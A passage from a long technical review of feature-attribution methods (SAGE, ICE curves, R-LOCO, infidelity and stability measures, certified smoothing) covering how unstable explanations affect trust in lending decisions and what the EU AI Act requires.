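SAGE was never more than 0.003 ahead of permutation importance, so this test gives little reason to prefer it. Dropping one feature and retraining did much worse on three of the datasets. On the digits, for instance, removing a single pixel hardly affects the retrained model. SAGE also uses the marginal rule in practice, so it has the same problem with unrealistic inputs as ordinary shuffling.

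Sarpong and Commey warn that a high global score isn't always a reason to select a feature. Suppose two identical columns together reduce the error by 10, and an unrelated third column reduces it by 4. If SAGE uses the conditional rule, the identical columns score 5 each and the third scores 4. Choosing the two highest-scoring columns reduces the error by 10, but choosing one of the identical columns and the third reduces it by 14.

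### Curves for everyone and curves for each case

The clinical guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against using SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and a patient's predicted risk. It recommends SHAP for single patients, but partial dependence and individual curves for overall patterns.

To draw a partial dependence curve, an analyst sets one feature to the same value in every row, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. The result shows direction and shape, which importance scores leave out. But it can still hide opposing effects, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, demonstrated with 1,000 simulated observations from this formula:

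y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + (10·x2 if x3 ≥ 0) + noise

The outcome falls steeply with x2 when x3 is negative and rises equally steeply otherwise, much like f = x1·s. In a boosted decision tree model trained on the data, the partial dependence curve for x2 suggested no meaningful effect.

Goldstein and colleagues recommend drawing a separate curve for each row, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In this example, the ICE curves form two groups, one rising and one falling. In the Boston housing data, the average curve for the age of the homes was almost flat, but the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the range of house values. Older homes had higher predicted values in areas where homes had more rooms than the median, and lower predicted values in other areas. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025)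 uses ICE curves for engineering models and also warns that average curves can hide interactions.

ICE curves show that a feature's effect varies but not which other feature is responsible. Goldstein and colleagues found the role of room numbers by colouring the curves, which requires guessing the right feature. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) automates this step with a method called GADGET. It splits the data as a decision tree does, choosing the splits that make the curves within each part as similar as possible, and draws an average curve for each part. For f = x1·s, a single split on s separates the rising lines from the falling ones, and the two average curves describe the model completely. In bike rental data, the hour of the day had different effects on working days and other days, which the overall average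 concealed. With hundreds of features, though, users would still have too many plots to examine.

### Importance within regions

Amoukou and Brunel also divide the data into regions, but they report importance scores instead of curves. Their method is R-LOCO, short for regional leave out covariates:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from all the features, and one more model for each feature that leaves it out. To explain an existing model, use its outputs as the outcomes.
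2. For each case, measure how much the prediction worsens when each feature is missing. This gives every case a list of costs, one per feature.
3. Cluster the cases whose lists are similar.
4. Average the costs within each cluster. These averages are the importance scores for that region.
5. For a new case, find the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values, and report that cluster's scores.

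The earlier switch example, X1 + X2 or X3 + X4 depending on the sign of X6, shows why the method clusters cases by how much leaving out each feature raises the loss. Where the model uses X1 + X2, leaving out X1 or X2 raises the loss by 1/3 on average, and leaving out X3 or X4 doesn't change it. Where the model uses X3 + X4, the pattern reverses, so these increases separate the cases by formula. Clustering by the feature values themselves works less well, because irrelevant features make similar cases look different.

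Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on this model and on two more complicated ones that also switch between formulas. They checked how many of the features in use received the highest scores, leaving out the switches:

| Method | Sums of features | With squares and square roots | With products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
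| One set of scores for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Random choice, calculated from the formulas | 40% | 33% | 50% |

R-LOCO did well on the first two models. On the third, its score fell to 67%, mostly because it didn't find the right regions. It reached 94% when given the right regions. Its lead over SHAP is less certain, because SHAP's 41% on the first model is only about half of what exact Shapley values should achieve.

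Amoukou and Brunel also used data on diabetes and Californian house prices. They set the features with the highest scores to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. On the diabetes data, the error grew most when they zeroed the features with the highest R-LOCO scores. On the house prices, this was true only for the top three features, after which another regional method did slightly better. However, setting features to zero can create unrealistic inputs, so the test partly measures how the model extrapolates.

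On the house prices, R-LOCO took 33.5 seconds to prepare and then 0.03 seconds to produce the explanations, compared with totals of 20.7 seconds for SHAP and 34.7 for LIME. R-LOCO therefore saves time mainly when there are many cases to explain.

R-LOCO fails on f = x1·s, as Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge with an equivalent example. If either x1 or s is left out, the best prediction is zero and the loss rises by x1² whatever the value of s, so the scores don't show which way the switch is set. To fix this, Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding to each list the signed difference between the predictions with and without the feature.

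But here that difference is the output, x1·s. It is 0.5 when x1 = 0.5 and s = +1, and also when x1 = −0.5 and s = −1. The longer lists separate positive outputs from negative ones but still mix the two settings of the switch, so the solution works only if x1 always has the same sign. GADGET works on this model because it compares whole curves.

*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) introduces ℓ-MCR, a method that starts from a single input and looks for a neighbourhood in which the model or the data behave consistently. It then measures model class reliance within that neighbourhood, which Fisher and colleagues defined as how much a feature matters across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one.

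The two methods should differ most when columns carry the same information. R-LOCO gives two identical columns low scores, because a retrained model can use one in place of the other. Model class reliance gives each column a range from low to high, since some good models use the first column and others use the second. The range shows how much good models could rely on each column, which may differ from how much the model under examination does. Tohidian and colleagues report that ℓ-MCR found local patterns in synthetic and real data that global methods missed.

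### Behaviour that the data don't show

All these methods depend on a dataset, so they can miss behaviour that is rare or absent in it. Suppose a model decides loan applications by income but approves any application that contains a certain reference code. If no application in the data contains the code, neither shuffling columns nor removing features will produce it, so every score will be the same as for a model without that rule.

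The scores are little better if the code is merely rare. Suppose it appears in one application in 10,000, and the model approves half of the other applications. The code's average absolute SHAP value is then about 0.0001, so an analyst would probably discard it as unimportant. A random sample needs about 30,000 rows to have a 95% chance of including even one such application. Regional methods need more than one such application, because a single case isn't enough to estimate a region's importance scores.

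Larger samples don't solve the problem, because applying an attribution to a very different input assumes that the model treats both inputs alike, and a hidden rule makes that assumption false. Casper and colleagues object that AI systems have too many possible inputs to understand from the outside. Their objection applies here too, since a thousand explanations of ordinary applications don't show what the code does.

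Attribution can still help, but only once someone has found an application that contains the code. If the applicant's income is too low for a loan, removing the code changes the decision, so leave-one-out gives the code a high score. In a long document, this could save a lot of searching. However, the unexpected approval may already have alerted the person to the problem.

### When an average is enough

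Global scores suit the many users who only want to know which columns a model relies on for the cases it usually receives. SAGE and permutation importance estimate clearly defined averages over a population, and the estimates become more precise as the sample grows. SAGE can calculate confidence intervals while it runs and stop when the largest standard error falls below, say, 1% of the range of the scores. Amoukou and Brunel think it is much less clear what SHAP values for single predictions measure.

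Covert and colleagues used SAGE to look for errors they had introduced into data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. In one test they moved every month forward by one, and in others they converted call lengths from minutes to seconds or hours. Each change made the model less accurate and noticeably changed the SAGE value of the altered column, which would help an engineer find the fault. An average works well here because the error affects the whole column.

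A global score can also be enough to show that a model uses a column it shouldn't. If s in f = x1·s stood for an applicant's sex, its SAGE value of 0.17 would show that sex affects the predictions, even though its average effect is zero. On real data, this check should use the marginal rule, because the conditional rule can give a positive score to a column the model doesn't use.

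## How stability is measured and guaranteed

Stability is only useful together with faithfulness, meaning that the scores correctly predict how the model's output responds when features change. A method that gives every feature of every input a score of 1 is perfectly stable, because no change to the input, the random seed or the settings affects its scores, but those scores contain no information about the model.

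### Measuring stability and faithfulness together

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of infidelity and a measure of sensitivity, called max-sensitivity. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores between an input and any neighbour within a chosen distance. Unlike the Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, it doesn't divide by the distance between the inputs, so it stays finite where the scores jump.

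The measure of faithfulness is called infidelity, and lower is better:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in output − actual change in output)²

When a test removes several features, the predicted change is the sum of their scores. The analyst chooses which removals to average over.

For the earlier model f(a, b) = 2a + b + ab, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the leave-one-out scores are 3 for a and 2 for b. Each score equals the change in output when that feature alone is removed. Adding the scores gives a predicted change of 5 when both are removed, but the true change is 4. The infidelity of the scores over the three removals is therefore (0² + 0² + 1²) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

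| Scores for a and b | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity within a distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the three removals: 2.67 and 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values: 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Leave-one-out: 3 and 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 1 for every input | 3.00 | 0 |

Which method has the lowest infidelity depends on which removals the test uses. If the test removes only one feature at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero. Yeh and colleagues proved that Shapley values have the lowest infidelity under the weights that KernelSHAP uses, and that the gradient has the lowest for tiny changes. Infidelity therefore can't show which method is best in general, but to use it, an analyst has to state which changes the scores should predict.

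Reducing an explanation's sensitivity can also reduce its infidelity. On handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image reduced its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. This can happen when the scores vary much faster than the model's output, because averaging partly cancels the errors at neighbouring points. But the two measures can conflict. On ImageNet photographs, the method with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33, against 1.16 for the plain gradient). Heavy averaging also moves the scores towards a constant, as in the thermometer example.

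A user study with sixteen participants tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people. Participants saw captioned pictures of birds and frogs and had to work out whether a classifier relied on the picture or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity and 47–53% of the time with three gradient-based explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the researchers had defined infidelity by removing either the picture half or the caption half of the input, so the explanation that minimised it was tailored to the participants' task. The study is therefore better evidence for tailoring an explanation to a question than for infidelity as a general measure.

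When several models fit the data equally well but rely on different features, averaging cannot make a ranking without ties both stable and faithful to every model. Suppose two features are interchangeable, and half of the models that training might produce rely more on the first while the other half rely more on the second. A ranking that stays the same for all these models must put one feature first, so it is wrong for half of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no stable ranking of such a pair can be right for more than half of the models. Reporting the two features as tied avoids the problem.

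### What newer measures vary

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measures, mentioned earlier, that divide the relative change in the scores by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its raw output. Higher values mean less stability.

The thermometer example shows how much this choice matters. The narrow LIME slopes change from (+1, −1) to (−1, +1), a change of 200% relative to the length of the original list. The formulas of Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues divide each number by its own original value, which fails if a unit in the network is at zero. Comparing the lengths of whole lists avoids this:

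| Change in the scores divided by | Size of that change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the readings | 1% | 199 |
| Change in the two units of the network | 141% | 1.4 |
| Change in the output | 0 | Depends on a minimum value |

The first result makes the explanation look very unstable, but the second is small because the network also switches units. For the third, the formula replaces the zero with a small minimum value, and a minimum of 0.001 gives a result of 2,000. This example isn't typical, because in experiments with seven methods on three tabular datasets, the results relative to the input were the lowest for every method. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average in the other two versions. Scores that never change would have got a perfect result of zero in all three.

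The reliability index that Sengupta and colleagues proposed in February 2026 covers more kinds of change. Separate versions add noise to the input, add redundant features, compare stages of training, shift the data or move to the next step in a time series. Each version computes the average change in the scores, called the drift, and converts it:

reliability index = 1 / (1 + drift)

To see whether reliable explanations are also useful, they trained simple models on the features each method ranked highest. The last column gives the share of variation in the outcome that these models explained.

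| Scores | Drift over time | Index | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 3.87 | 0.21 | 87% |
| Dependent only on the label | 0.59 | 0.63 | 73% |
| The average explanation, for every input | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| Constant | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |

Anyone who chose a method by this index alone would pick one of the two least useful. The index also depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying the scores in the first row by ten would reduce their index from 0.21 to 0.03 without changing any ranking.

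The comparison between methods has further problems. On electricity data from Norway, random scores drifted by only 0.006 over time, which gives an index of 0.99, while Integrated Gradients had an index of 0.51. One of the drifts reported for SHAP is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. The framework is useful as a list of things to vary, but these results are a poor basis for choosing a method.

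In August 2026, Conti and colleagues proposed a measure called attribution separability. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same input, varying only its random draws, and measure how separate the scores of two features are, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). They then find how far down the ranking the features remain clearly separated.

Suppose two features' average scores differ by 0.02, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores follow bell curves, the separability is 0.55, and 24% of runs put the features in the wrong order. With 16 times as many samples, the standard deviation typically falls to 0.005. The separability is then 0.98, and about one run in 400 puts them in the wrong order.

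For random forests, SHAP separated at least as many top features as LIME did on 74–100% of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On two datasets, SHAP's scores hardly varied. But both methods used the same background data, so the test left out the variation from drawing a different background sample. A method that always returned the scores 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would pass this test perfectly, while one that gave all features the same score would fail because the distributions would overlap completely.

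### Guaranteeing similar scores for similar inputs

These measures describe only the cases an analyst tried. A certificate mathematically guarantees stability for all changes up to a certain size, including untested ones.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a certificate for image explanations that works with any attribution method:

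1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and explain each noisy copy.
2. In each explanation, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if it gets the same mark in more than a share τ of the copies. Otherwise, make no claim about it.

A certified pixel then keeps the same mark under any change to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The procedure estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level.

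For example, with pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75 give a limit of 0.10. The limit is a distance over the whole image. A change spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image could alter each by only 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A change to a single value could be as large as 26 steps. More noise raises the limit but makes the classifier less accurate.

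Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers. They also measured whether certified pixels lay on the right object and whether deleting them reduced the classifier's confidence, because a method that always returned the same map would otherwise score best. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, and the perturbation-based RISE gave the best balance across these measures. Perturbation-based methods require a lot of computation, because every noisy copy needs its own explanation. If one explanation takes 5,000 model runs, 100 copies take 500,000.

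### Multiplicative Smoothing

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, guarantee a different kind of stability. They use the scores to select features, such as the top 25%, and consider the selection stable if adding more features to it doesn't change the model's prediction.

In one example, a Vision Transformer classifier labelled a photograph "goldfish" with 99% confidence. Given only the 16 of 64 patches that SHAP scored highest, it still predicted "goldfish" with 96% confidence. Adding one more patch from the same photograph changed the prediction to "axolotl" with 55% confidence, so the 16 patches weren't enough to determine the prediction. Testing every possible combination of additional patches directly would take 2^48 runs, or about 281 trillion, because each of the other 48 patches can be present or absent.

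Multiplicative Smoothing avoids this search by changing the model:

1. Keep each feature with probability λ and set the others to zero.
2. Run the original model on what remains.
3. Repeat this with different random masks and average the class probabilities. The averages are the output of a new, smoothed model.
4. Give the smoothed model only the selected features, and subtract the probability of its second most likely class from that of the most likely one.
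5. Divide this gap by 2λ. The result, rounded down, is the number of features that anyone can add without changing the smoothed model's prediction.

The proof starts from the fact that an added feature matters only under the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of all masks. Under those masks a class probability can change by at most 1, so its average over all masks changes by at most λ. Adding r features can therefore lower the leading class's average by at most rλ and raise the second class's by at most rλ. The leading class stays ahead as long as 2rλ is smaller than the initial gap between them. With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, r must be below 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4, so adding any two patches cannot change the predicted class.

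If 64 patches are masked independently, averaging over all masks takes 2^64 runs. The proof requires only that each feature appear in the right share of masks, so Xue and colleagues drop independence and use one shared random number to determine the whole mask. This leaves 64 distinct masks, so they can run all of them and compute the average exactly.

Since the gap can't exceed 1, the guarantee can never cover more than 1/(2λ) features. For a selection of 16 out of 64 patches, this gives:

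| λ | Most patches the guarantee can cover | Selected patches in an average run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/96 | 48 (all the others) | 0.17 |

A guarantee for four patches requires the original model to predict the class with near certainty from an average of two patches at a time. A guarantee for all 48 is not achievable because the model would receive a blank image in most runs.

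Accuracy falls as λ gets smaller, even though Xue and colleagues trained the models further on masked inputs. ResNet50, an image classifier, lost the most accuracy. Vision Transformer and RoBERTa, a language model, lost less, and the researchers consider the overall loss small. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so an auditor can't use it to certify the original. It is also conservative, since a search for added features that changed the smoothed model's prediction often found none until about half of the features were involved.

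This kind of stability doesn't ensure that similar inputs get similar explanations. In the earlier example of two passages that both give the year a bridge opened, selecting either passage alone is stable, because adding the other doesn't change the answer. A method could select the first passage for one prompt and the second for a nearly identical prompt, and both selections could be stable.

Selecting every feature is also trivially stable, because there are none left to add. A useful selection must therefore be short as well as stable. Xue and colleagues added features in order of their scores until the selection met their conditions. SHAP's ranking tended to need the fewest features, though the differences were often small.

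### Guarantees for most additions

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the requirement that every addition keep the prediction. They estimate the share of additions that do, which they call the stability rate. The procedure is to add a random set of up to r features to the selection, check whether the prediction changes, and repeat. The number of repetitions N must satisfy

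N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. With both at 0.1, N is 150, so 150 random additions are enough to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence. An error of one percentage point would take about 15,000. Neither number depends on how many features the input has.

This works on the original model, without smoothing, and gives informative results for much larger additions. In tests on images with 196 patches, Jin and colleagues estimated rates for additions of up to 100 patches, where Multiplicative Smoothing can guarantee nothing at practical values of λ.

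However, the stability rate can be high even when adding one particular feature changes the prediction. If only one of the 48 patches turned the goldfish into an axolotl, the stability rate for adding at most one patch would be 98%. Jin and colleagues also give a shorter test. If 22 random additions in a row leave the prediction unchanged, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions change it. The goldfish selection would pass this test about 64% of the time. The conclusion would be correct, but it would not protect against someone who deliberately chose the decisive patch. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical guarantees may be insufficient where the stakes are high.

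On image classifiers, selections based on LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those based on gradients, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found LIME the least stable method on handwritten digits. The two tests used different models and data, and they also measure different things. LIME can find patches that are enough for a prediction even if its scores change considerably when the image changes slightly.

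Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They proved that smoothing moves a lower limit on the rate closer to 100%. With λ = 0.5, for example, a limit of 60% becomes 80%. The real gain could be smaller, because the proof assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, while averaging over masked inputs may reduce the model's confidence.

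The rate also depends on how the analyst selects features and removes the others. Jin and colleagues always selected the top 25% and set everything else to zero, so most of each test image was blank. Their guarantees apply to the model's responses to such images. Replacing the missing patches with something else could give a different rate for the same selection.

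## What unstable scores mean for trust

Suppose a lender's model adds 0.5 points for every €1,000 of an applicant's annual income and adds points for other features, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below a threshold. One applicant earns €40,000 and misses the threshold by two points. If the background data are all past applicants, who earned €45,000 on average, income gets a Shapley value of −2.5 points. If they are only the past applicants whom the lender refused, who earned €34,000 on average, income gets +3 points. As in the earlier house example, both scores are exact and differ only because the background data differ.

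The applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision. Another €4,000 of income would have been enough, but someone who reads that income counted in their favour has no reason to mention a second job or check the income figure. If a clerk typed €40,000 instead of €48,000, the mistake lowered the score by four points and caused the refusal.

A score of +3 for a below-average income makes it look as if the model rewards low earnings, so a developer checking whether the model works as intended may spend days searching for a fault that doesn't exist.

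If a lender switched background data during the year, an auditor comparing decisions could find that two applicants with the same income received opposite reasons, which looks like unequal treatment. A dishonest lender could also choose the background data to hide a feature's influence. If the model is linear, background rows whose average age matches each applicant's would keep age out of every explanation. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes several ways to produce explanations that make a biased model look acceptable, a practice known as fairwashing.

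Trusting an explanation means believing it correctly describes how the model behaves. Trusting a model means believing it will work well on future cases, and trusting a decision means believing this particular refusal was right. One kind of trust doesn't guarantee another. A correct explanation may show that the model relies on age, which is a reason to trust the model less, and a good model will still wrongly refuse an applicant if someone mistypes the applicant's income.

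Real explanations can differ even more than in this example, because random sampling adds to the effect of the background. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two SHAP runs on the same loan application, which the model refused with confidence both times. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

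That case is extreme. For the same type of model on the same German loan data, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. But on a larger credit dataset, two runs gave different top features 43% of the time.

### When explanation methods disagree

Using several methods doesn't establish which explanation to trust, because the methods often contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

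The data scientists judged agreement by which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought that the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one method lists income (−), existing loans (−) and loan length (−) as the top three features for a refusal, and another lists existing loans (−), income (+) and savings (−). The measures give these results:

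| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features on both lists | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same place on both lists | 0 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Features on both lists with the same sign | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same place and sign | 0 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Order of features the user selects, here income and existing loans | −1 |
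| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of selected features in the same order | 0 of 1 |

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used enough samples that drawing more barely changed the scores, so little of the disagreement comes from the random seed. On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more on photographs, sharing 95% of their top features.

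Some of these figures mean little without a comparison to chance. COMPAS had only seven features in this study, and two random selections of five share 71% of their entries on average, so high feature agreement there is weak evidence that two methods agree. For texts of about 44 words, the average length here, two random rankings would put only about 2% of the words in the same place, so even 10% rank agreement is better than chance. Rank agreement is also very strict, since moving the first feature to the end of an otherwise identical list lowers it from 100% to zero.

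A second study tested how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and one of the gradient methods only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats much of the purpose of an explanation, because faults in a model are often unexpected.

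Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that practitioners had no shared procedure. Some disagreements disappear once users decide whether they need a slope or a comparison with a baseline.

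### Do people notice?

People trust a model less when they see its explanations conflict, according to the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025). Experts in learning science read pairs of explanations about students, from either two accurate models or two human teaching assistants. They trusted the models considerably less when the two explanations for a student differed a lot, but their trust in the teaching assistants, who gave the same information as the models, didn't change. As the explanations diverged, the experts also used fewer of the features to plan help for the student.

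The experiment comes close to testing the effect of unstable scores, but it compared two models rather than two runs of one method. One of the conflicting explanations also gave more reasons that a teacher could act on, so inconsistency may not be the only cause of the loss of trust.

At work, people usually see only one explanation and have nothing to compare it with. This was also true in the fraud and credit study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. None of the eight versions of Shapley values made reviewers more accurate, but several made them more confident. The table lists the versions from most to least stable under small changes to the input. The first column of numbers gives each version's average stability rank, where 1 is best. An odds ratio above 1 for confidence means reviewers were more confident than without an explanation, and one above 1 for clarity means they found the version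 clearer than average.

| What replaces removed features | Stability rank | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values within a range | 2.8 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from the data, each drawn separately | 3.5 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from the data, drawn together | 3.7 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Zero | 4.1 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Values that fit the remaining features | 4.7 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| The average | 5.2 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
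| Values that would change the prediction | 5.2 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Rows with a particular output | 6.8 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The four less stable versions all raised reviewers' confidence more than the four more stable ones. Instability is unlikely to be the cause, because reviewers saw only one explanation per case and couldn't detect it. The versions also differ in other ways, and their stability ranks varied widely between datasets. Still, a reviewer's confidence didn't indicate whether the explanation was stable. Neither did its clarity, since reviewers found both the most and the least stable versions confusing.

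A good explanation can lower trust by revealing a model's faults. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested how people read six kinds of display, including LIME and SHAP charts, for the loan decisions of biased models. Participants who understood a display better noticed more bias, and those who noticed more bias had less trust. The estimated effect of understanding on trust was −0.63 through perceived bias and close to zero otherwise. Participants understood LIME best but trusted another display most. Asking users only whether they trust an explanation could therefore favour one that hides the model's faults.

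### Finding a fault that nobody knows about

Developers often use attributions to look for shortcuts, such as an X-ray classifier's reliance on a hospital's label. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions reveal such shortcuts by deliberately building faulty models. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that the model learned to associate it with that class.

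To confirm the fault, they added the mark to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every mark and class. They could then judge the explanations against a known answer.

When the images contained the tag, attribution maps of faulty models usually highlighted it. But maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, often highlighted it too. On X-rays of hands, the normal models' maps had a similarity of about 0.5 to an ideal map showing only the tag, where identical images score 1. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

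A harder test used images without the mark, as a developer unaware of the fault might. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no useful warning of the mark. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because for three of the four attribution methods the maps from faulty and normal models had a similarity of only about 0.3 to 0.4, which the researchers class as weak. The maps therefore differed, but a developer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with.

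They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants not warned about possible faults, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with attribution maps. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. This group used a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has named.

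All the attribution methods in these experiments used gradients, so the results don't directly measure LIME or SHAP. But both would miss a tag that isn't in the images, just as they would miss the reference code in the earlier loan example if no application contained it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different methods expose unknown faults, and argues more optimistically that some may be effective.

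LIME's success with the newsgroup classifier fits this pattern, because the misleading word "Posting" was both common and plainly irrelevant. A fault is much harder to find if it affects something the features don't represent, such as blur spread across a whole background.

### What regulators ask for

Financial supervisors recognise instability as a problem. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) list it among the notable limitations of explanation techniques, along with inaccuracy and the risk of misleading explanations. They found that only a few national authorities have guidelines on managing model risk, and that many of those guidelines don't mention explainability. In one guideline, authorities in the United Arab Emirates ask firms to monitor the stability of the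 model, but a model can be perfectly stable while its explanations change from run to run.

According to their summary of international guidance, insurance supervisors could allow complex AI systems if the insurer also uses a tool such as LIME or Shapley values and recognises its limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, insurers could consider simpler models instead. The summary includes no test for when a tool falls short. An obvious test would be to rerun the tool and check whether the main reasons for a refused claim are reversed.

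Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn against demanding too much explainability. They would accept less of it in exchange for better performance, given adequate safeguards, because complex models may manage risk better. According to the Swiss banking-law site CDBF, the paper proposes requiring more explainability for more important uses, so an internal chatbot would need less than a system that affects customers.

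The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people the right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

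This wording doesn't require stable explanations. If two SHAP runs share none of their top three features, a lender could send the applicant either list as the main elements of the decision. A list that changes with the random seed arguably isn't meaningful, but the article doesn't settle the point. The article also doesn't require attributions, so a lender could instead explain how its points system works.

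The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. For the group of systems Article 86 refers to, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, points out that the Act's general starting date hasn't changed. The right to an explanation may therefore already apply, although the obligations for high-risk systems don't yet.

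### Cheap hypotheses or readable models

There is still a strong case for perturbation-based methods, which work on any model and often take seconds on tables and short texts. Galinkin criticises them but notes that people who learn to read Shapley values can use that skill on many kinds of model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

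For this purpose, instability does limited harm. If the feature behind a fault reaches the top five in only half of all runs, three independent runs have an 88% chance of showing it there at least once. The developer can then test each suspected feature with a few more queries. False leads take up the developer's time but don't harm applicants.

The defence fails if nobody tests the features that the method flags. Galinkin cites research in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or completely random, and concludes that relying on these methods may be worse than not using them. That seems too harsh for a developer who checks every flagged feature, but it is a fair warning about a refusal letter that presents the output of a single run as the reasons for the decision.

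The alternative is a model that people can read directly. The lender with the points system could tell the applicant that they were two points short and that each extra €1,000 of income adds half a point. This explanation needs no random sampling or background data, so it can't change between runs. It also answers the applicant's question, whereas the impossibility theorem implies that even an exact Shapley value may not.

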